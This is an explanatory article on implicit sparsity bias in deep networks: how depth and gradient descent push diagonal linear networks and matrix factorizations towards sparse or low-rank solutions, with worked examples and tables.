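# Implicit Sparsity Bias in Deep Networks: How Depth and Gradient Training Favour Sparse Weights

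## Sparsity, depth and the preferences of gradient descent

Implicit sparsity bias is the tendency of a training procedure to end at a solution with few large weights, even though many other solutions fit the data just as well and the training objective does not reward sparsity. The best-understood examples are networks with several layers that multiply one another, all adjusted at once by gradient descent. The bias matters to engineers who want to shrink trained networks, and to theorists who want to explain why a model with far more weights than training examples can still predict well on new data.

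### Many exact fits

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and passes the results on, usually after a simple nonlinear step such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A weighted sum and its nonlinear step are together called a neuron, and the multipliers in the sum are called weights. Image networks often use filters, which are small grids of weights that slide across the picture.

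Training begins with a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on the training data. Gradient descent calculates how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. Stochastic gradient descent does the same using one example, or a small batch, at each step. Theorists often study gradient flow instead, the limit of infinitely small steps. Gradient flow is easier to analyse, as Chou, Maly and Rauhut (2026) point out in *Compressive Sensing*, but only versions of gradient descent can run on a computer.

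When a model has more weights than training examples, it usually has infinitely many exact fits. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) reports an experiment in which an image network with about 1.65 million weights learned to classify 50,000 small photographs into ten classes. With the correct labels and no explicit regularization (no added penalty or similar device to restrain the model), the network reached 100% accuracy on the training images and about 86% on new ones. With random labels it also reached 100% on the training images, but about 10% on new ones, which is chance. A network that flexible could presumably fit the correct training labels and still get most new images wrong. Ordinary training doesn't produce such a fit, and the loss can't explain why, since it is essentially the same for that fit as for the one training finds.

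Implicit bias, or implicit regularization, is the tendency of a training procedure to reach some solutions rather than others that fit equally well, without a penalty term that favours them. In *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) look for a penalty that, if added explicitly to the loss, would produce the same result as the procedure produces without it. Such a penalty may not always exist. Chou and colleagues doubt that a single formula of this kind can always describe a nonlinear network with many layers, and Rudoler and colleagues note that rigorous analysis mostly covers simple settings. For that reason, much of the exact theory concerns linear networks, which leave out the nonlinear step.

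### One equation with two unknowns

The smallest useful case is a linear model with two coefficients, a and b, and one training example. The example has inputs 2 and 1 and target 2, so the loss is zero at every point on the line 2a + b = 2.

We need a measure of size to rank the points. The l2 norm is the ordinary length of a vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The l1 norm is the sum of the entries' absolute values. An lp penalty with p below 1 sums the absolute values raised to the power p, so p = 1/2 sums their square roots. Four points on the line compare as follows.

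| (a, b) | l2 norm | l1 norm | lp penalty, p = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (0.8, 0.4) | 0.89 | 1.20 | 1.53 |
| (0.5, 1) | 1.12 | 1.50 | 1.71 |
| (0, 2) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.41 |

The l2 norm is smallest on the line at (0.8, 0.4), which uses both inputs, while the l1 norm is smallest at (1, 0), which uses only one. Moving from (1, 0) to (0.95, 0.1) lowers the sum of squares from 1 to about 0.91, because the new coefficient of 0.1 adds only 0.01 when squared. The same move raises the sum of absolute values from 1 to 1.05, because a small coefficient adds as much per unit as a large one.

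In the last column, where p is below 1, spreading weight over two coefficients is penalized even more heavily than under the l1 norm, so the pull towards sparse points is stronger. But (0, 2) now has a lower penalty than the points next to it on the line, and a search that only moves downhill could get stuck there. Mathematicians call such a penalty non-convex. The l1 norm avoids this problem on this line because it falls steadily from (0, 2) to (1, 0). As p shrinks towards zero, the lp penalty approaches a count of the non-zero entries. Chou and colleagues explain that minimizing that count directly is computationally intractable in general, and that the l1 norm is its standard convex substitute.

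### Where a one-layer model ends up

Suppose gradient descent trains a and b directly, starting from (0, 0), with half the squared error as the loss. The gradient is the error, 2a + b − 2, multiplied by the input vector (2, 1), so every step changes a by twice as much as b. With a step size of 0.1, the coefficients go to (0.4, 0.2), then (0.6, 0.3), then (0.7, 0.35), and each step halves the remaining error. They stay on the line a = 2b and converge to (0.8, 0.4), where it meets the line of exact fits. This is the exact fit with the smallest l2 norm, even though the loss includes no penalty on the size of the weights.

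The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives the general argument. Each update adds a multiple of a training input, so weights that start at zero remain a weighted sum of training inputs. If training reaches an exact fit, any other exact fit differs from it by a vector that leaves the training predictions unchanged and is therefore perpendicular to every training input. That vector is also perpendicular to the weights, so by Pythagoras adding it makes them longer.

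Chou and colleagues prove that one-layer gradient flow on the squared error ends at the exact fit nearest to its starting point. From (0, 1), for instance, it ends at (0.4, 1.2). *Direction Matters* (2020) describes the same behaviour for gradient descent and stochastic gradient descent when the step size lets them converge. The nearest exact fit is also the smallest only when training starts at zero.

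With a thousand inputs and ten examples, the fit with the smallest l2 norm will generally put some weight on every input. This isn't necessarily bad, and a small norm doesn't reliably indicate good predictions. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* reports a smallest-norm fit on a standard set of handwritten digits with a norm of about 220 and a test error of 1.2%. Transforming the images with wavelets raised the norm to 390 but lowered the error to 0.6%. Whether training reaches a good solution depends on the problem, even when that solution is sparse.

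### The same functions, written as products

We now write each coefficient as a product of two trainable numbers, a = u₁u₂ and b = v₁v₂. This is the simplest diagonal linear network, a linear model in which each coefficient is a product of N numbers, one per layer. Here the depth N is 2. Gradient descent updates u₁, u₂, v₁ and v₂, which are the stored weights. The products a and b are the effective weights, the coefficients of the function the network computes.

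The two-layer model can represent the same functions as the one-layer model, since setting u₂ and v₂ to 1 recovers every possible pair (a, b) and every choice of the four numbers gives a linear function. But training takes a different path. If all four stored weights start at 0.1, so that a and b both start at 0.01, training with very small steps brings the effective weights to about (0.95, 0.10). A one-layer model that starts from the same a and b ends at about (0.80, 0.40). If the stored weights start at 0.01 instead, the two-layer model ends at about (0.995, 0.010), even closer to the l1 solution. The loss and the training example are identical in all of these runs. The results differ because the gradient of each factor is proportional to the other factor, so the coefficient that gets ahead also speeds up.

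Gissin, Shalev-Shwartz and Daniely (2019), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, make the same distinction between functions and dynamics for linear models with non-negative coefficients, each written as a single weight raised to the power N. This doesn't change what the model can express, but it trains very differently. A blog post, *A Primer on Implicit Regularization*, plots the training paths for two coefficients and one example. The plain model goes to the nearest point on the line of exact fits, while the "deep" version goes to sparser points. The post also covers fractional powers, which don't correspond to any real network and which favour coefficients of similar size instead. This toy example is useful because it shows that the way the coefficients are written can push the result towards or away from sparsity.

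Theorems extend the toy result to larger problems. Chou and colleagues show that diagonal networks of two or more layers approach the smallest l1 norm when their starting weights are small, and *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) derives a modified l1 norm for infinitesimal starting weights. Depth alone is not enough to favour a small l1 norm, since Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020) show in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* that a two-layer model with very large starting weights goes back to the l2 solution.

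### Four things called sparsity

Researchers use the word "sparse" for several properties of a network, and a network can have one of them without the others.

A network can be sparse in the sense that few of its effective weights are non-zero. The solution (1, 0) is sparse in this sense, so the function depends on only one of its two inputs. Theorems about diagonal linear networks concern this kind of sparsity.

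The size of a network's file depends on how many stored weights are non-zero, and there can be many of these even when the effective weights are sparse. Take u₁ = u₂ = 1, v₁ = 5 and v₂ = 0. The effective weights, which are the products uᵢvᵢ, are (5, 0), so half of them are zero, but three of the four stored weights are non-zero. The gap can be wider in a network with fully connected layers. Suppose one input feeds two neurons, each with weight 1, and the output adds the first neuron and subtracts the second. Without a nonlinear step the two contributions cancel, so the effective weight is zero although every stored weight is non-zero.

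Sparsity may also mean few active neurons or filters. Consider a layer with four inputs, four neurons and sixteen weights. If each neuron reads a different single input, twelve weights are zero and all four neurons still do something. If one neuron has only zero weights and the others have none, only four weights are zero, but an engineer can delete that neuron and keep a smaller, fully dense layer. Hoefler, Alistarh and colleagues (2021), in *Sparsity in Deep Learning*, stress that scattered zeros require the computer to record where the surviving weights are, whereas removing whole neurons or filters leaves a network that runs efficiently on ordinary hardware. Mehta, Kim and Theobalt (2018), in *On Implicit Filter Level Sparsity in Convolutional Neural Networks*, report filters that became inactive during training without any pruning. Such filters differ from a ReLU neuron that outputs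 zero for one picture but not for the next, which Hoefler and colleagues class as ephemeral sparsity.

Low matrix rank is the property furthest from the everyday meaning of sparsity. A matrix stretches space by certain factors along a set of perpendicular directions. These factors are its singular values, and its rank is the number of them that are not zero, so low rank means sparsity in the list of singular values. The two-by-two matrix filled with ones has no zero entries, but its singular values are 2 and 0, so its rank is one. The two-by-two identity matrix has full rank even though half its entries are zero. Gissin and colleagues prove that, for one kind of model that multiplies whole matrices together and is started in a particular way, the singular values follow the same equation as the coefficients of their simpler model. This kind of theorem about rank does not imply that any entry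 of the matrix is zero.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) review deep linear networks in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* and find a recurring bias towards low rank, with networks learning some components of a task before others. Small initial weights, greater depth, noisier gradients and an explicit l2 penalty all strengthen this bias.

### Zero and nearly zero

In the two-layer runs above, b finished near 0.10 or near 0.010, depending on the start, but not at exactly zero. Strictly speaking, a vector is sparse when few of its entries are non-zero, and the positions of those entries form its support. A vector is only compressible when a few entries account for nearly all of its magnitude but the rest are not exactly zero. Chou and colleagues measure compressibility by the error that remains after keeping only the s largest entries. For (0.95, 0.10), keeping one entry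 leaves an l1 error of 0.10.

Counting the zeros in a trained network therefore requires choosing a threshold. Schoots, Jackson and colleagues (2024), in *The Propensity for Density in Feed-forward Models*, base theirs on accuracy. They remove the smallest 2% of the weights in each layer, test the network, and repeat without retraining until validation accuracy has dropped by 5%. The share of weights left is the effective density. Allowing a larger drop in accuracy would give a lower density for the same network.

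Other researchers put the threshold on the size of a weight. *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm* (2020) counts inactive filters using a learned multiplier that scales each filter's output, and compares the result with an earlier count by Mehta and colleagues. Its threshold was ten times higher, which should classify more filters as inactive, but it found fewer than 5%, while the earlier work sometimes found more than 50%. Differences in training are therefore more likely than the thresholds to explain the gap.

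### Pruning and penalties

Engineers can also make networks sparse on purpose by pruning them. In the most common schedule that Hoefler and colleagues describe, engineers train a dense network to convergence, remove the parts that seem least important, and usually retrain the rest. Pruning can show how many small weights training left behind, as in the measurement by Schoots and colleagues, but the fact that a network still works after pruning does not show why those weights were small.

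An l1 penalty, known in statistics as the lasso, changes the objective. Adding 0.4 times the l1 norm to the loss in the two-coefficient example moves the minimum to (0.9, 0). The second coefficient is exactly zero, but the model predicts 1.8 where the target is 2. The two-layer model without a penalty fits the target exactly but leaves b small and nonzero.

Real training often mixes these causes. Mehta and colleagues trained their networks with an l2 penalty or weight decay, which shrinks all stored weights a little at each step. Neither is designed to make filters inactive, so the resulting sparsity can fairly be called implicit, but depth and plain gradient descent don't explain all of it.

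For each case, we therefore need to ask what is sparse, what caused the sparsity, and what depth changed. The question about depth is the easiest to get wrong, because a deeper network usually differs from a shallow one both in the functions it can express and in the path its training takes. Only a comparison that holds the set of expressible functions fixed, as the two-coefficient example does, can separate these two differences.

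## Products of weights: how small weights are left behind

In the two-coefficient example, the coefficient that got ahead also sped up. Gissin and colleagues found a model simple enough that one equation describes this effect at every depth. They used it to work out how small the starting weights must be for a network to learn its weights one at a time, and found that the answer changes sharply between two layers and three.

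### One equation for every depth

In their linear model, each effective weight s at depth N is w^N, where w is a positive stored weight. The power w^N represents a product of N separate factors that start equal and therefore stay equal. The labels come from a linear model of the same kind, with target weights s*. Because the inputs are independent Gaussian variables and the supply of examples is unlimited, the average squared error is the sum of (s − s*)² over all the weights. Each weight therefore trains independently of the others.

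Gissin and colleagues divide this sum by 2N², so that runs at different depths take similar amounts of time. Gradient flow then changes the stored weight at the rate

dw/dt = (1/N) · w^(N−1) · (s* − s).

By the chain rule, s changes N · w^(N−1) times as fast as w does. Multiplying the two expressions gives

ds/dt = w^(2N−2) · (s* − s) = s^(2−2/N) · (s* − s).

The factor (s* − s) is the remaining error. When N = 1, the exponent 2 − 2/N is zero and this is the only factor, so a one-layer model closes the same fraction of every gap per unit of time, whether the target is large or small. With more layers, the speed of an effective weight also depends on its current size through the factor s^(2−2/N). The other N − 1 copies of w scale both the gradient of w and the effect of a change in w on s, so the power w^(N−1) enters twice. The result is gradient-driven sparsification, in which small effective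 weights lag behind large ones even though the loss penalizes neither.

Comparing a weight of 0.001 with a weight of 1, when both have the same error left to correct, shows how strong the effect is.

| Depth N | Exponent 2 − 2/N | Speed of the 0.001 weight relative to the weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | the same |
| 2 | 1 | 1/1,000 |
| 3 | 4/3 | 1/10,000 |
| 4 | 3/2 | about 1/32,000 |
| no limit | 2 | 1/1,000,000 |

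The third layer slows the small weight by a factor of ten, and all later layers together can slow it by at most another factor of a hundred. *A Primer on Implicit Regularization* points out that a model with each weight written as an exponential, s = e^w, behaves exactly like an infinitely deep one.

At N = 2, the solution is an S-shaped curve. The weight stays near its starting value for a long time, rises quickly and then levels off at its target. Gissin and colleagues adapt a result from *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* by Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), who derived such solutions for deep linear networks, with long plateaus followed by rapid drops in error.

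### When weights grow one at a time

Suppose two effective weights start at the same small value s₀ but have different targets. The weight with the larger target grows faster, and if s₀ is small enough, it can nearly reach its target before the other has visibly moved. This sequential growth is called incremental learning. The separation is complete only in the limit as s₀ goes to zero. In practice both weights move from the first step, so Gissin and colleagues call learning incremental if, at some moment, the weight with the larger target has reached at least a fraction f of it while the other is still at or below a fraction q of its own target. They require f to be above 3/4 and q to be below 1/4.

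Their main theorem bounds the largest start that still gives incremental learning. Write m for the smaller target and r for the ratio of the larger target to the smaller. At N = 2 the largest start lies between

q · m · (q/(rf))^(1/((1−f)(r−1))) and q · m · (q/(rf))^((1−q)/(r−1)).

At N = 3 or more it lies between

q · m · [(1−f)(r−1)/(1+(1−f)(r−1))]^(N/(N−2)) and q · m · [(r−1)/(r−q)]^(N/(N−2)).

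At N = 2, r − 1 is in the denominator of an exponent, so the required starting value becomes exponentially small in 1/(r − 1) as the two targets get closer. At N = 3 or more, r − 1 is in the base, so the required starting value shrinks only as a power of r − 1. That power is 3 at N = 3 and 2 at N = 4, and it approaches 1 as depth grows.

For the proof, Gissin and colleagues rearrange the depth equation into an integral for the time a weight needs to reach a given fraction of its target. They require the weight with the larger target to reach a fraction f of that target no later than the other weight reaches a fraction q of its own. The integrals are hard to solve for s₀, so they replace the error term with its largest or smallest possible value. The simplified integral contains the logarithm of s₀ when N = 2 and a negative power of s₀ when N is 3 or more.

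A rough calculation of early growth shows the same split. While a weight is tiny, its error is nearly equal to its target, so ds/dt is about s* · s^(2−2/N). At N = 2 this is exponential growth at the rate s*. By the time the weight with the larger target is nearly full size, the other weight has reached roughly s₀^(1−1/r). With a starting value of 0.0001 and targets near 1, that is 0.01 for r = 2 but about 0.43 for r = 1.1. Halving the starting value lowers the 0.43 by only about 6%.

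When N is 3 or more, the growth rate rises as the weight grows, so the weight spends nearly all of the delay close to its starting value. By the time the weight with the larger target starts to grow quickly, the other has grown only by a factor of roughly [r/(r−1)]^(N/(N−2)). For r = 2, this factor is 8 at N = 3 and 2 in the infinite-depth limit. The factor doesn't depend on the starting value s₀, so halving s₀ also halves the size of the lagging weight at that point.

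### A numerical example

Learning counts as incremental here if the weight with the larger target reaches 90% of its target before the other passes 10% of its own. With targets of 2 and 1 and N = 2, the first weight reaches 1.8 after a time of ½ ln(9(2 − s₀)/s₀), and the second reaches 0.1 after ln((1 − s₀)/(9s₀)). Both times are about 5.1 when s₀ is about 0.00069, and learning is incremental for any smaller s₀. The table gives the corresponding thresholds for other depths and for a closer pair of targets.

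| Targets | N = 2 | N = 3 | Infinite depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 0.00069 | 0.0145 | 0.048 |
| 1.1 and 1 | 3.5 × 10⁻²¹ | 0.000092 | 0.0074 |

These are starting values of the effective weights. The stored weights are larger, since each is the Nth root of its effective weight. For targets of 1.1 and 1, the stored weights must start below about 6 × 10⁻¹¹ in a two-layer model, which is smaller than anyone would use in practice, but only below about 0.045 in a three-layer model.

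The theorem describes the trend much better than it predicts these numbers. For targets of 2 and 1 at N = 2, its bounds on the threshold are roughly 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ and 0.007, while the true value is 0.00069. Gissin and colleagues say that the bounds could be tighter and that their point is the dependence on r.

Two-layer models can also learn incrementally. With targets of 10 and 1, they do so from any starting value below about 0.05. Extra depth helps separate weights of similar importance, so little of it is needed when a few inputs matter a great deal and the rest hardly matter.

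All of this assumes infinitely small steps. Gissin and colleagues also prove a version of the result for ordinary gradient descent at N = 2. It requires a step size below about 0.83 divided by the largest target and, again, an exponentially small initialization. For deeper models they give only an approximate argument about the first step, because the equation no longer has an explicit solution that they can convert into steps.

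### Small weights stop growing but hardly shrink

The mechanism does very little to push small weights towards zero. If an input has no bearing on the label, its target is zero and the equation becomes

ds/dt = −s^(3−2/N).

A one-layer model shrinks such a weight exponentially. With two layers (N = 2), the weight falls only as 1/(1/s₀ + t), and greater depth slows the decay further. A weight that starts at s₀ = 0.01 halves in 0.69 units of time at N = 1, 100 units at N = 2, about 530 at N = 3 and 15,000 in the infinite-depth limit. Part of the increase comes from dividing the loss by N². Without that division, the times at N = 2 and N = 3 would be 25 and about 59, still far longer than with one layer.

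At N = 2, a useful weight with target 1 takes 6.8 units of time to grow from 0.01 to 0.9, and in that time the irrelevant weight falls from 0.01 to 0.0094. In a one-layer model, the same growth takes 2.3 units, and the irrelevant weight falls from 0.01 to 0.001. So on this problem, the one-layer model is better at removing an irrelevant weight.

Incremental growth also does not guarantee a sparse result. The toy model has only one best solution, and every weight reaches its target if training continues long enough, so dense targets produce a dense model at any depth. Training produces a sparse model when a few weights are enough to fit the data. The error and the gradient then disappear before the later weights have grown, so those weights stay near their starting values. The later weights can stay small when the data allow many exact fits, or when an engineer stops training early, for instance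 because the labels are noisy.

Gissin and colleagues compare the order in which weights grow to the order in which orthogonal matching pursuit, a standard greedy method for sparse regression, selects inputs. At each step, this method adds the input that most improves the current fit, then refits all the inputs chosen so far. They used a depth-5 model with an initialization of 0.0001, and allowed negative coefficients by writing each coefficient as the difference of two fifth powers. Each problem had 1,000 candidate inputs and 80 equations. Over 100 runs at each level of sparsity, the two methods chose very similar inputs when the solution used few inputs, and agreed less as it used more. Gissin and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the initialization and step size not being infinitesimally small.

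### The same lag in matrices

The singular values of a product of N square matrices also follow the depth equation, provided that each matrix starts as the same multiple of the identity and the target is symmetric with no negative eigenvalues. Small singular values therefore lag behind large ones, which pushes the product towards low rank.

Gissin and colleagues tested this on matrix sensing, where the task is to recover an unknown matrix from weighted sums of its entries. Their matrix was 50 by 50 with rank 4, and they used fewer measurements than it had entries. They started from small random weights instead of the identity, which gave initial singular values of about 0.0001. The one-layer model failed to recover the matrix, and its fifth singular value was clearly above zero. In the deeper models, the singular values grew one after another. With the smallest data set, those that had already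 grown shifted whenever a new one appeared, presumably because the model could now move to a different fit of higher rank. Gissin and colleagues conclude that the phases have to be far enough apart for each fit to settle before the next begins.

Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019) show in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* that the speed factor appears with any sufficiently smooth loss, not just squared error. Each singular value σ of the product moves at a rate proportional to σ^(2−2/N) times how quickly the loss would fall as σ grew. Their proof assumes that neighbouring layers start out balanced, a matching condition that small random weights nearly satisfy.

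Experiments by Arora and colleagues are also good evidence that the gap between two layers and three exists outside the toy model. They filled in the missing entries of 100-by-100 matrices of rank 5 or 10, starting from random weights with a standard deviation of 0.001. When they revealed only a few entries, depths 3 and 4 recovered the matrix much more accurately than depth 2. With many entries, all depths did well. Depth 4 was indistinguishable from depth 3. Smaller starting weights strengthened the tendency towards low rank at depth 2 but had no observable effect at depth 3. They suspect that depth 2 could eventually match the deeper models, but only with starting weights far smaller than people normally use.

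Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, explain why the starting size matters so much less at depth 3. If a rank-one matrix fits the data, all but one singular value should be zero. At depth 2, the others end up at least roughly as large as the starting size raised to a power below 1, and that power is close to zero when two directions in the data are almost equally strong. This is the matrix version of the s₀^(1−1/r) above. At depth 3 or more, they end up proportional to the starting size itself. Li and colleagues prove this for the first phase of learning and conjecture it for later phases, with experiments in support. They also find that going well beyond three layers brings little improvement.

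At depth 2, they argue that gradient flow from vanishingly small initial weights follows a greedy procedure. It finds the best fit it can with rank one, and raises the rank by one only when it can make no more progress. This can conflict with the idea that training minimizes a norm. They construct a 4-by-4 matrix with six known entries that has both a rank-one and a rank-two completion. The singular values of the rank-two completion sum to 400, the smallest possible sum. Gradient flow goes to the rank-one completion, whose singular values sum to 20,002.

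Results for single weights therefore don't automatically carry over to matrices, even though the same equation can govern their sizes. Berthier and Pillaud-Vivien (2026), in *Incremental Learning in Mirror Flows*, analyse a broad family of training dynamics that includes diagonal linear networks. In the limit as the initial weights go to zero, the effective weights of a diagonal network jump from one resting point to the next, but in a matrix model from the same family, the solution keeps moving while the rank stays fixed. They advise caution about extending results from diagonal networks to matrix factorization or other architectures.

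### Networks with a nonlinear step

Gissin and colleagues extend the equation to one nonlinear network, in which each neuron squares its weighted sum and the output is the sum of these squares. The output depends on the weight matrix W only through the product of W and its transpose, which makes this a two-layer product like those above. But the ordinary squared error doesn't lead to the depth equation, because it adds a term for the total error across all singular values to the growth rate of each one. This shared term makes small and large singular values grow together.

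To recover the depth-2 equation exactly, Gissin and colleagues replace the squared error with the variance of the error, which ignores any constant offset. A more natural remedy is to keep the squared error and give the network a trainable constant, which quickly absorbs the shared term. In their experiments with a rank-4 target, the singular values grew together and overshot when the network had no constant, and on a small data set it reached a solution of higher rank than necessary. Adding the constant, set to its best initial value, made growth more incremental, and the network found the low-rank solution.

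For more common activation functions, such as tanh, the evidence is mainly about how long the first plateau lasts. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) studies fully connected networks in which some layers start at a small scale ε and the others at a scale of 1. If only one layer starts small, the time before learning takes off doesn't depend on ε. With two such layers it grows as log(1/ε), and with k ≥ 3 such layers it grows as 1/ε^(k−2). The linear model has the same divide between two and three layers, but there it depends on the total depth rather than the number of layers that start small.

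However, a long plateau doesn't by itself imply incremental learning. Rawal and DeWeese prove that when the network has a single output, the different features of the target leave the first plateau together, in proportions fixed in advance by the target and the data. Their theory covers only that first departure, so it doesn't settle whether features separate later. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* gives a broader account of stepwise learning, in which fully connected, convolutional and attention networks begin with solutions that need few hidden units and move on to solutions that need more, so the sparsity is in the number of units rather than in the weights.

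### Classification

The speed factor s^(2−2/N) also appears in binary classification. Gissin and colleagues use a loss that falls exponentially as an example moves further onto the correct side of the boundary. This loss never reaches zero, so the weights never stop growing, and the argument for sparsity therefore differs slightly from the one for regression. Once the weights that have already grown can separate the classes, their further growth shrinks the gradient for every weight, and the small weights fall further behind in relative terms. Gissin and colleagues present this as intuition and test it by experiment.

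Gissin and colleagues generated 200 random examples with 100 inputs each and labelled them with a rule that used only four of the inputs. One-layer models ended near the maximum-margin solution, the boundary that stays as far as possible from the nearest examples, which was not sparse for these data. Deeper models ended much closer to the sparse rule, especially when their initial weights were small. Existing theory predicts that the initial weights should stop mattering for these networks if training continues forever. Gissin and colleagues see no contradiction, because their runs were finite. They found a similar pattern in linear convolutional networks, where frequencies take the place of individual inputs.

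### Unequal starts and correlated inputs

In the toy model all weights start equal, so the order in which they grow depends only on their targets. Real networks start from random weights. *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* covers unequal starting values for products of separate factors, in the limit where all the starting values shrink together. At N = 3, the time an effective weight needs to become large is a distance, which depends on the starting values of its three factors, divided by a speed, which is the strength of the correlation between the weight's input and the label.

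If all three factors of a weight start at the same value c, the distance is 1/c. With targets of 2 and 1 and independent inputs, the weight with the smaller target will grow first if its factors start more than twice as large as the other weight's. At N = 2, this head start matters less as the starting scale shrinks, because the growth time depends only logarithmically on the starting values. The three-layer model separates weights more cleanly than the two-layer model, but the order in which they grow depends more on chance.

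The assumption of independent inputs is harder to drop. When inputs are correlated, the growth of one weight changes the error that drives the others, which can slow or reverse their growth. An input that looked useful at the start of training may prove redundant once another weight has grown. With fewer examples than inputs, such interactions are unavoidable, and the targets alone no longer determine where training ends.

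## Regression that fits the data exactly: the solution each depth reaches

We can find the solution a diagonal linear network reaches without tracking each weight through training, even when the inputs are correlated and outnumber the examples. If gradient flow reaches an exact fit, that fit minimizes, among all exact fits, a function of the effective weights whose form depends only on the depth and the starting weights. The derivation for two layers takes a few lines.

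### What two layers conserve

Take one input with effective weight β = uv, and let g be the correlation between this input and the remaining error, summed over the training examples. Under gradient flow on half the squared error, each factor changes at a rate proportional to the other:

du/dt = g · v and dv/dt = g · u.

Both u² and v² therefore grow at the rate 2guv, and the difference u² − v² never changes. The sum u + v grows at the rate g(u + v), while u − v shrinks at the rate g(u − v). Suppose training starts from u = 2√α and v = 0, so that the effective weight starts at exactly zero and the conserved difference is 4α. If G is the running total of g over training time, then u + v = 2√α · e^G and u − v = 2√α · e^(−G), which gives

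β = α(e^(2G) − e^(−2G)) = 2α · sinh(2G).

For this input, the formula depends on training only through the number G. Since g is a sum of input values multiplied by errors, the vector of all the G's is a weighted sum of the training inputs. Inverting the formula gives 2G = arcsinh(β/2α), where arcsinh is roughly linear near zero and roughly logarithmic far from it.

The weights of a one-layer model started at zero are a weighted sum of training inputs, and here the same holds for arcsinh(β/2α). A convex function reaches its minimum over the exact fits where its gradient is a weighted sum of training inputs, because such a gradient is perpendicular to every move that leaves the predictions unchanged. So the network ends at the exact fit that minimizes the function with derivative arcsinh(β/2α). Integrating gives

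Q(β) = Σ [β · arcsinh(β/2α) − √(β² + 4α²) + 2α],

with one term for each input. This function is the hyperbolic entropy, and Woodworth and colleagues derived it as the implicit penalty of the two-layer network. They assumed that training reaches an exact fit. Chou, Maly and Rauhut (2023), in *More is Less*, prove that it does whenever an exact fit exists.

### Large starts and small starts

When α is much larger than the final weights, arcsinh(β/2α) is close to β/2α and Q is close to the sum of β²/4α. Training then ends near the solution with the smallest l2 norm, as it does for a one-layer model. In this case, called the kernel regime, the factors are so large that they need to change only slightly to fit the data, so the gradient of the output with respect to each factor hardly changes during training. The network behaves like a linear model with fixed features, or equivalently a kernel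 method, which predicts from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs.

When α is very small, the slope of Q at a weight β is about ln(β/α), which equals ln(1/α) + ln β. The first term is the same for every weight and becomes much larger than the second as α shrinks, so Q becomes proportional to the l1 norm. This is the rich regime, in which the factors grow to many times their starting size and the network can select features.

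Q approaches the l1 norm slowly because the approach depends on a logarithm. With α = 10⁻⁴, the slope of Q at a weight of 0.01 is half the slope at a weight of 1, whereas the l1 norm has the same slope at both. With α = 10⁻⁸, the slope at 0.01 is still 25% lower than at 1. Small weights are therefore penalised less than under a true l1 penalty, and too many of them remain.

The relative sizes of the starting weights matter in the kernel regime. Woodworth and colleagues show that for large starts the l2 penalty on each effective weight is divided by the square of its starting factor, so inputs with larger factors receive more weight. In the small-start limit at N = 2, the penalty no longer depends on these factors and becomes the plain l1 norm.

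A sufficiently wide network can be in the kernel regime even if its initial output is close to zero. Woodworth and colleagues also study a wide version of the model, in which each input has k pairs of factors with random starting values. The pairs' contributions largely cancel, so the initial effective weight is small, but the scale that controls the bias is larger by a factor of √k.

### Three or more layers

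The two-layer weight uv can also be written as the difference of two squares, ((u + v)/2)² − ((u − v)/2)². The natural extension to depth N is β = w₊^N − w₋^N, with both w₊ and w₋ starting at α^(1/N). Gradient flow changes w₊ at the rate N · g · w₊^(N−1), so the power w₊^(2−N) falls at the rate N(N − 2)g. The same steps as before give

β = α[(1 − z)^(−N/(N−2)) − (1 + z)^(−N/(N−2))],

where z is G multiplied by N(N − 2)α^((N−2)/N). The vector of z's is again a weighted sum of training inputs, and every z lies between −1 and 1.

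As α shrinks to zero, a weight can stay non-zero only if the bracket becomes enormous, which requires z to approach 1 for a positive weight and −1 for a negative one. For weights that shrink to zero, z can be anything from −1 to 1. These are exactly the conditions for a minimum of the l1 norm, whose slope is 1 at positive weights, −1 at negative weights and anything in between at zero. Woodworth and colleagues conclude that the network reaches the l1 solution at every depth of two or more if the starting values are equal and vanishingly small. *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (2023) gives the same derivation and limit.

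Adding a layer doesn't always make the regression solution sparser, a result Woodworth and colleagues call surprising. One-layer gradient flow ends at the exact fit nearest to its start. If a deep network starting near zero did the same in the space of its stored weights, it would minimize their sum of squares. This is equivalent to an lp penalty on the effective weights with p = 2/N, which favours sparsity more strongly as N grows. But gradient flow on a product of weights doesn't generally go to the nearest exact fit. At N = 2, it does so for very small and very large starting weights, but Woodworth and colleagues find that it reaches a different solution in between.

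Two examples, both with target 1, show the difference. Their inputs are (1, 0, 0.4) and (0, 1, 0.4). The weights (0, 0, 2.5) fit the data with one input, and the weights (1, 1, 0) fit it with two. Their l1 norms are 2.5 and 2, so a network whose weights start small and equal ends at the two-input solution, whether it has two layers or twenty. For a three-layer network, the nearest-fit rule would use p = 2/3, which gives penalties of about 1.84 and 2, and would wrongly predict the one-input solution.

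### How small is small enough

Depth does change how quickly the solution approaches the l1 limit as the starting weights shrink. The table gives the final value of the second weight in the earlier example, which has inputs 2 and 1 and target 2. The l1 solution is (1, 0) and the l2 solution is (0.8, 0.4). α measures the size of the starting weights on the scale of the effective weights.

| α | N = 2 | N = 3 | N = 4 |
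|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 0.01 | 0.097 | 0.041 | 0.028 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.010 | 0.00067 | 0.00035 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.0010 | 0.0000075 | 0.0000035 |

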